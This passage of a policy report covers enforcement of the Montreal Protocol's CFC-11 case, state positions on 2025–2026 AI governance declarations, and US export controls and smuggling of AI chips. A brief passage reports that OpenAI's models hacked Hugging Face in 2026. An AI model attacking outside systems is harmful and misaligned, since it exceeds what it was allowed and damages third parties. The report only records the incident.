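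The other parties gave China time to fix the problem and never formally blamed or punished it. They would not consider punitive measures until someone had independently verified EIA's findings, according to Space Daily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions*. Involving the Multilateral Fund in the review left open both financial penalties and extra help, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*. Japan warned that it might be hard to keep contributing to the fund at the same level if recipients were still producing CFCs. The fund's executive committee welcomed China's plans and suggested an outside study of what had caused the illegal trade, and China agreed to report back at two later meetings, according to UNEP's *Statement by the Chair of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund*.

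The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) thought this response too soft. Its *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* argued that the scale of the trade exposed the treaty's weak enforcement. The criticism is fair on detection, since outside scientists and campaigners found the violation years after it began. It is less convincing on punishment, because a public finding of guilt might have made the government more defensive, and the parties needed its police to find the factories.

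The case offers much less guidance on a state that cheats deliberately. The culprits were companies, many of them small, and their government was willing to shut them down. If Beijing had ordered the production itself, the stations would still have detected the gas, but they could not have identified the factories, and no foreign inspector had the right to search for them. The parties would have had to persuade or punish China, as other governments tried to do with North Korea over its plutonium. The trade ban would have been little help, because it was designed for use against countries outside the treaty and China was a member.

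### Monitoring since 2021

Montzka and colleagues estimated that unreported production had added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the stock in foam, which will leak out slowly and cause some damage for decades. The leaks will also make new cheating harder to recognize, because scientists have to distinguish them from emissions caused by new production. If production stays low, though, Montzka and colleagues expect the effect on the ozone layer to be limited.

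The treaty now faces a similar dispute over HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product. Scientists have found more of it in the air than reported data explain, and suspicion has again fallen on China. According to Yang, the United States proposed a decision on these emissions in 2024, and China answered with its own draft before the parties agreed on a text. China raised its penalties for ozone violations the same year.

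The protocol's compliance committee has also become busier. In July 2025 it scheduled its first two-day meeting in ten years to handle an unusually long agenda, which included systemic compliance problems (UNEP, 2025). The committee still prefers correction to punishment. When Armenia wanted to revise its baseline figures for one group of chemicals, the committee invited it to supply the missing evidence by March 31, 2026, or request a verification report (UNEP, *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*).

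Progress on new measuring stations has been slow. China planned to start monitoring ozone-depleting gases from its own stations in 2022, but in 2024 Yang described the network as still at the groundwork stage. That year the parties approved $400,000 to assess possible station sites in poorly covered regions, more than six years after the first CFC-11 study. Until such stations operate, illegal production in much of Africa, South America or western Asia could show up in the global total without anyone being able to trace it.

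## Which states joined, stayed out of or resisted AI agreements in 2025 and 2026

By early December 2026, no binding international agreement limited the training of advanced AI models. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, mainly protects human rights and doesn't oblige governments to apply it to national security. The AI safety texts that followed are voluntary, and none includes a published procedure for checking compliance. Spoiler states have few commitments to break so far, but governments' responses to these texts give some idea of how they would treat a stronger agreement.

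| Date | Text or vote | Support | Main absences or opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit statement | About 60 countries, including China | United States, United Kingdom |
| February 2026 | Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | 35 countries | United States, China |
| February 2026 | New Delhi AI Impact Summit declaration | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | None of the leading AI powers |
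| February 2026 | UN vote on the members of a scientific panel | 117 countries | United States and Paraguay against |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | United States, China, Russia |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Nine countries by the second day | United States, China |
| November 2026 | Russia's UN resolution on AI governance | 79 countries | 57 against, 47 abstaining |

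The United States and China have each joined some AI agreements. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which called for little beyond voluntary cooperation. It refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement, when Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The United Kingdom also refused, objecting that the statement was too vague about governance and national security, but signed the Paris Call the following year. China has joined civilian declarations more readily than military ones.

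### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

The September text came from Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. Warnings from AI researchers had alarmed Støre, who argued that governments would step in if the heads of three arms companies said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). He recruited other leaders partly by text message, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, answered within ten minutes (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, 2026).

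In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders say they want companies to test the most advanced ("frontier") models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed."

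That last request goes further than any other text in the table, because it mentions both verification and thresholds. But it commits the signatories only to exploring the idea, with no deadline. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch on September 21, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The United States and China, which could directly regulate most of the companies with the most capable models, did not sign.

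French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers on November 9, in Paris and by video. The resulting declaration, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), places heavier demands on companies than on states. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut the models down, including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," which leaves them to decide when that is. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories support rapid alerts about serious incidents. But the signatories see value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with handling such incidents.

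The signatories published differing texts of the declaration. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both list verification among the areas that urgently need results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word from the same list. The difference has no legal effect, since the declaration doesn't explain what anyone would verify or how.

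Canada's list names six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak.

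OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call even though the US government did not, so it has some influence over American models. Google and Meta did not sign. A company that signed can also go back on its commitment when a competitor gains on it, and the other signatories could do little about it.

Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that British officials want to take international AI security to the G20, a group of large economies that the United Kingdom will chair in 2027. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to an announcement from his office. The United Kingdom had already promised closer work on AI security and international governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of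 intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China and Russia, but it works by consensus, so any of the three could weaken or block the compact.

### The UN panel and the secretary-general's deadline

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses research on non-military AI and can't inspect or regulate anyone, but the United States still opposed it as an overreach of the UN's authority when the Assembly voted on its members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Russia, China and America's European allies all voted in favor.

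The American vote did not stop the panel, because the Assembly decides by majority. In June the experts warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm," according to a timeline on un.dk. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A year may be enough to agree on principles, but the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate, and its inspection rules were among the hardest parts. Guterres also can't make any government attend talks.

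AI companies have also asked governments to do more. On September 23, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI threatened global security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems for verifying one another's promises, followed by a global alert system, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Amodei's proposed ban would add little to the existing ban on biological weapons, which already covers weapons made with AI. It could still be useful if it led to verification, which the existing ban lacks.

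### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The United States and China have dealt with each other mostly outside these forums. Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026 and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first AI dialogue, although their officials had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, in talks that were never repeated.

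Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the White House announced the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two governments set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The name makes the agreement sound more ambitious than it is, because AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people.

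The US and Chinese governments both confirmed the AI incident channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the White House did not define "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it's unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

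In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Because the victim was a private company and no military system was involved, Washington could plausibly have decided that the channel didn't apply. Beijing could decide the same if Chinese models hacked a Chinese company. Without a definition, neither government can accuse the other of failing to report.

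Governments can also stop using a channel when they need it most. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. China could likewise end the AI dialogue for reasons unrelated to AI, and the United States could suspend it during a trade dispute.

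Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

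The first version would seem to require a person's involvement in every strike, while the second would let a general order an offensive and leave AI systems to choose each target, because a human had launched the operation. Neither makes clear whether a human is "involved" when an officer approves hundreds of recommendations an hour without time to examine them. President Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in November 2024, that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is also unverified, but it covers a single, well-defined decision.

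China's published account of Shenzhen is more general. Xi called for coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and the Chinese foreign ministry said Trump favored cooperation on superintelligence. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the ministry's account. Neither government has published a joint text of the military promise, so outsiders have only Bessent's description of it.

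### The American case against global governance

American officials distinguish between talking to other governments about AI and letting an international body make rules for it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed diplomacy with China but wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," according to Stan. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he again opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology, but acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management.

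The administration's reasons have been fairly consistent since 2025. It believes that heavy regulation would slow an industry the United States leads, and that losing the lead to China is the greater danger. Bessent called that lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration also complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of their technical standards. Trump wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice) on the morning of his September summit with Xi, and argues that existing law is enough.

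Part of this case is sound. A voluntary code without verification restrains only those who choose to obey it, and a country that slowed down while a rival secretly did not could end up less safe. Large committees can also take longer to develop standards than developers take to build several generations of models. But these objections are reasons to ask for verification, and the administration has not published terms on which it would accept international rules. The Justice Department is also inadequate protection against foreign models, which worry Bessent most.

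The US administration has been willing to restrict frontier models on its own. According to Capacity, it forced Anthropic's latest models offline shortly before the 2026 G7 summit to comply with export controls. Macron was glad that American officials recognized the danger but criticized their response as "strictly nationalist." The episode suggests that the administration objects mainly to sharing authority over AI.

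Stan reports that the United States, which chairs the G20 in 2026, also asked the group not to govern AI. This request was milder than the threats the United States made over the shipping charge. There is no comparable evidence that it has threatened governments for signing the Call for Control or the Paris Call.

### China's position and the doubts about it

China presents itself as the power that wants common rules. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. That month China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China describes the organization as a way to share AI with the developing world. At the White House in September, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "under human control." Hours earlier, Trump had written that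 he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed with him.

Some governments have practical reasons to prefer China's approach. Pakistan, a founding member of the new organization, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology." Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American restrictions on chip exports and of rules that would favor a few leading companies. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the council that when OpenAI's models attacked his company, safeguards prevented closed American models from helping with its defense, so his team used an open Chinese model. These are honest objections to particular terms, and drafters could answer them with guaranteed access to safety tools and exemptions for less capable models.

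China's own commitment is harder to judge. Any government can support keeping AI under human control without giving anything up. China didn't sign the Call for Control or the Paris Call, both of which mention independent evaluation. It also stayed out of the A Coruña declaration on military AI. Xi wants looser American chip controls, so calls for cooperation may partly be a way to get them. But China already makes companies register public AI services with regulators before launching them, which is more than American federal law requires. Those rules focus heavily on political content, but they show that Beijing will restrict its own companies.

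The best test of China's sincerity would be an offer that required it to give something up, such as inspections of Chinese data centers in return for inspections of American ones. The United States has not made that offer, so China has not had to refuse it. Until one of the two countries makes such an offer, China's statements could reflect either sincere concern or a wish to look responsible while the United States refuses.

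### Russia's resolution and the autonomous weapons talks

Russia supports the UN as the place to discuss civilian AI. In late November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved Russia's resolution endorsing the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected and that the vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said AI should not be the monopoly of a few states or companies and that the resolution's supporters wanted a digital future free of dictates from such states and companies, according to Алешин's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026).

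The panel had won 117 votes in February, so dozens of governments that supported it apparently didn't want to support Russia's resolution about it. Distrust of Russia after its invasion of Ukraine may be part of the reason. The resolution covers only non-military AI, however, and Russia has behaved quite differently on weapons.

Since 2014, governments have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Decisions require consensus. At the convention's 2021 review conference, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia, the United States, India and others opposed this, and the conference agreed only to keep talking. In March 2022, Russia refused to approve the agenda for an expert group session, complaining that travel restrictions discriminated against its delegation, so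 the experts had to meet informally. Russia later used the same tactic to delay talks on biological weapons and cyberspace.

The experts have since drafted possible rules, and in September 2025 a group of 42 states said the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The experts' mandate required them to report to the convention's next review conference, in November 2026. A single objection there is enough to deny them a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

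In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 156 to 5 for a resolution calling for progress on autonomous weapons. The opponents were Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The United States also prefers existing law and voluntary principles, but it voted for similar resolutions before 2025.

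China has said it supports a ban only on autonomous weapons it calls "unacceptable." Under its 2022 definition, a weapon must have five features at once, including that nobody can stop it after launch and that it can learn to exceed its designers' expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would leave China and every other country free to build most of the autonomous weapons that armies are developing.

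Supporters could leave the consensus forum and write a treaty by majority vote, as governments did with land mines in 1997, but Russia, the United States and probably China would stay outside. The Mine Ban Treaty still made mines less respectable and reduced their use for years. However, an army would probably lose more by giving up fast autonomous drones while its enemy keeps them than by giving up mines, and countries bordering Russia have recently withdrawn even from the mine treaty.

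### Who would gain from spoiling an AI agreement

No government has agreed to a cap on AI training, so by Stedman's definition nobody can yet spoil one. Whether a state would want such a cap to fail depends largely on its position in the AI industry.

A leading state may have reason to resist a cap on training runs even if it worries about accidents. In an example with invented numbers, a cap makes an accident less likely, which is worth 5 to each of two countries. It also lets the follower catch up, which is a loss of 8 for the leader and a gain of 8 for the follower. The leader loses 3 overall and the follower gains 13. The follower would still expect to gain 8 if it thought the danger was imaginary. The follower's support and the leader's opposition are therefore poor evidence of how much either country worries about accidents.

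The United States is in roughly the leader's position, and so far it is mostly a holdout. It declined to sign the Call for Control and the Paris Call but did not stop others from signing. Bessent took part in the Paris Call discussions and proposed the incident channel with China. The US vote against the scientific panel and its request to the G20 come closer to spoiling, since both were attempts to stop other governments from acting together. The United States will be a spoiler if it begins to punish countries for joining an AI agreement, as it threatened to do over shipping. It can't yet claim to be an honest objector, because that would require having terms it was willing to accept.

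China, as the follower, would gain from a cap that applied equally to everyone. But it would lose from an agreement that froze each country at its current level, since that would make the American lead permanent. A follower may also sign a cap and cheat, because a secret project is worth more when the leader has stopped advancing. So far, China has acted most like a supporter whose promises are untested. It hasn't obstructed the civilian talks, and it has joined a bilateral channel that the United States proposed. Its narrow definition of autonomous weapons is a better reason for suspicion, because it allows China to support a ban that would hardly affect it.

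A country that hosts large data centers might profit by staying outside an agreement and renting them to companies that want to avoid its limits, much as a tax haven profits because other countries collect taxes. If the agreement collapsed, those companies could train their models at home and the host would lose their business, so it would want the agreement to survive without applying to it. That makes it a holdout and potentially a free rider, but not a spoiler. It could still do great damage by accident, because the parties might abandon their own limits in response to its clients' models.

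No government has openly offered itself as a haven from AI regulation. The United Arab Emirates, which is building some of the world's largest data centers with American partners, signed the Call for Control, as did Singapore, Bahrain and Kazakhstan. The Call imposes no obligations on them yet, but a government planning to attract companies trying to avoid regulation would have had little reason to endorse an international institution with verification powers. These countries also depend on imported chips, so suppliers could set conditions on how the chips are used.

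Isolated states have different motives. North Korea has too little computing power for a cap to constrain it soon, but it could demand money or an easing of sanctions in return for joining, as it did in 1994, when it agreed to freeze its reactor in return for fuel oil. Such a state wants the agreement to last as long as it can keep getting concessions. Apart from its vote on autonomous weapons, North Korea has done little in the AI talks to reveal its intentions.

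Russia is less isolated and has more ways to obstruct. It has no frontier AI industry comparable to America's or China's, so it would lose little by slowing others, and its support for the UN panel fits that interest. Its interests are different on autonomous weapons because it is using drones on a large scale in Ukraine and expects to need them. It has opposed any new binding rule on these weapons, whatever the wording, so it fails the test for an honest objector, as the United States did over biological inspections in 2001. Russia is obstructing the creation of a treaty it doesn't want. If an AI agreement gave it a veto, it could use that veto as leverage in disputes over sanctions or Ukraine, even if it had no objection to the agreement itself.

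## Export controls on AI chips as a test of enforcement

Most proposed AI agreements would deny advanced chips to a state that breaks the rules. The United States has been trying to deny them to China since October 2022, so its export controls are the best available evidence of how well that penalty works. China has much less computing power than the United States, but smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands of restricted chips, and Chinese companies have rented others abroad. The US government has also repeatedly changed the rules on which chips China may buy.

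### Chokepoints in the supply chain

Very few companies can make leading AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces nearly all of Nvidia's. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

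American software or equipment goes into nearly every advanced chip, and on that basis Washington claims the right to control chips made abroad. It still needs help from allies. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and the United States offered exemptions to Japan and the Netherlands for adopting controls like its own, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

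### American policy since 2022

The 2022 US rules restricted sales to China of chips above a set performance level and of equipment for making advanced chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that the rules covered civilian buyers because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives its armed forces access to commercial technology, so blocking only the military is impractical. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults the first rules for relying too much on the speed of connections between chips, which manufacturers could easily adjust, and for underestimating what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. The United States tightened the limits in October 2023 and added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

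In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, but it reversed the decision in July. China then restricted imports of the H20. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, Trump agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government collecting a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

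American officials approved exports of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. China let in a limited number in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

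### How many chips smugglers brought in

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024. It simulated two kinds of resale through third countries, one by small traders and the other by cloud companies acting as fronts, and based order sizes on reported cases. The results ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of China's capacity for training AI models, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

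Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a later and larger estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, counts a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 as two H100-equivalents. The estimate combines two methods. The first started from indictments and news reports of missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then allowed for false allegations and undetected smuggling, giving a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the amount each was likely to sell, giving a median of 700,000.

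Much of that range comes from uncertainty about what share of smuggling is detected. Suppose half of the 300,000 missing chips reached China. If those 150,000 were a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total would be 600,000. A detection rate of 10 percent would raise it to 1.5 million, and 80 percent would lower it to about 190,000. Epoch's central guess of 25 percent draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a good guide to chip smuggling.

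Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents over the same two years. Zakaria built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch borrowed parts of CNAS's method, so the similarity of their results is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

By Epoch's figures, China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own production. Smuggled chips would have supplied 19 percent of its total at the low end of Epoch's range, 35 percent at the median and 57 percent at the high end. Even the low end, 290,000 chips, would be a serious problem for a cap on AI training. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 10,000 H100-equivalents for a month, so 290,000 could carry out 29 of these runs at once.

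### The prosecutions

In November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) said it had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The table lists the main cases with a published value.

| Defendants | Date announced | Alleged value |
|---|---|---|
| Two people linked to ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars |
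| Four people linked to Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | About $3.9 million |
| Hao Global and its owner, Texas | December 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempted exports |
| Three people at Super Micro Computer | March 2026 | $2.5 billion |
| Owner of a technology company in California | October 2026 | More than $300 million |

Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty, but most of the larger allegations have not reached a verdict. The dollar values in these cases can also overstate how much hardware reached China. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, though it also says that most of the servers went there. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that prosecutors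 accuse the group of using fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. Inspectors under an AI agreement would likewise have to confirm that the machines they count are real.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how long it can take to establish where exported chips went. News reports cited by Epoch AI say Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and records of its $13.3 billion in contracts don't show that the hardware reached China, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026). On December 8, 2026, AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported that a newly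 unsealed indictment accuses a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to send servers to China for Megaspeed.

Spending on enforcement has been small compared with the trade it is meant to stop. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made more than twice as much from three reported deals as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) spent in a year on enforcing all export controls.

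### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on computers abroad. This was generally legal until November 2026, so Epoch's totals exclude it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

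In its new rule, in force since November 19, the department instead uses its power over exports. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

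The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance," which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A company with that many chips would need more than a year to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The limit is strict if operators can find out who ultimately owns their customers, which can be harder than tracing hardware.

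The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-headquartered companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to chips. The United States, which used similar threats to block the shipping charge, is using these to make other countries help enforce its own policy.

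### Whether the controls have slowed China

China had roughly 8 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Some of the gap with the United States reflects higher spending by American companies, but Chinese developers also wanted more American chips than they could get legally. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 with publicly known hardware were trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. But the Financial Times reported in 2024 that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, so the shortage may not have affected everyone.

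Critics argue that the controls give China a reason to replace American technology. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although the controls were meant to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese chips dominated the domestic market by August 2026. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April that it was a disservice to the United States to "concede that market". Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives, because a customer that has switched to Chinese chips and software is harder to threaten with a cutoff.

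The controls probably sped up China's push for semiconductor self-sufficiency, which became a national goal in 2015. China also restricted the H20 and slowed imports of the H200 after Washington had allowed both. Selling more chips might therefore not have preserved Nvidia's position for long. The limits on manufacturing equipment should hold better than the limits on chips. A smuggler can resell a server to almost anyone, but an extreme ultraviolet machine weighs more than 150 tonnes and needs ASML's engineers to install and maintain it.

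The performance of Chinese models suggests that the chip shortage has not left their developers far behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity for open-weight models generally. These comparisons leave out unreleased models. They also don't measure how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments it can run, which a chip shortage would limit most. Still, a penalty that sets a state back by only months would do little to deter it from breaking a treaty if it expected a decisive advantage.

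### Checking a chip's location

CNAS recommended that chip designers add software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. A trusted computer at a known location would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key and send it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Because the signal makes a round trip, a reply that takes t milliseconds must come from within 150t kilometers of the computer.

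For example, if a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The coast of Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. Someone trying to cheat could delay the reply, which would make the chip look farther away, but couldn't make the signal travel faster. Slow replies are inconclusive because a 30-millisecond reply could come from anywhere within 4,500 kilometers. Signals in cables travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route, so the trusted computers would have to be fairly close to the data centers.

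The key also has to stay inside the chip, because anyone who copied it could answer location checks from somewhere else. The authorities would need a register of each chip's owner and expected location, and staff to investigate chips that stop responding, since either a broken chip or a stolen one could do so. Even a perfect check would show only where a chip is, not which customer is using it remotely or what that customer is training.

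The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to track exported chips. As drafted, the tracking could rely on inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

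Buyers may object to tracking technology in chips even if it works. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible "backdoors" in the H20 chip, citing American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

Congress became more interested in November 2026, when Huang resigned. Technopolis News reported that he resigned partly because of an affair with the head of a company under investigation over chip smuggling. The attorney general has said that prosecutors found no evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia. The Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers considered adding to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed on December 3 to attach three export-control bills. One would ban sales to China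 of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Congress has not yet voted on the final package.

### One country's controls and a shared agreement

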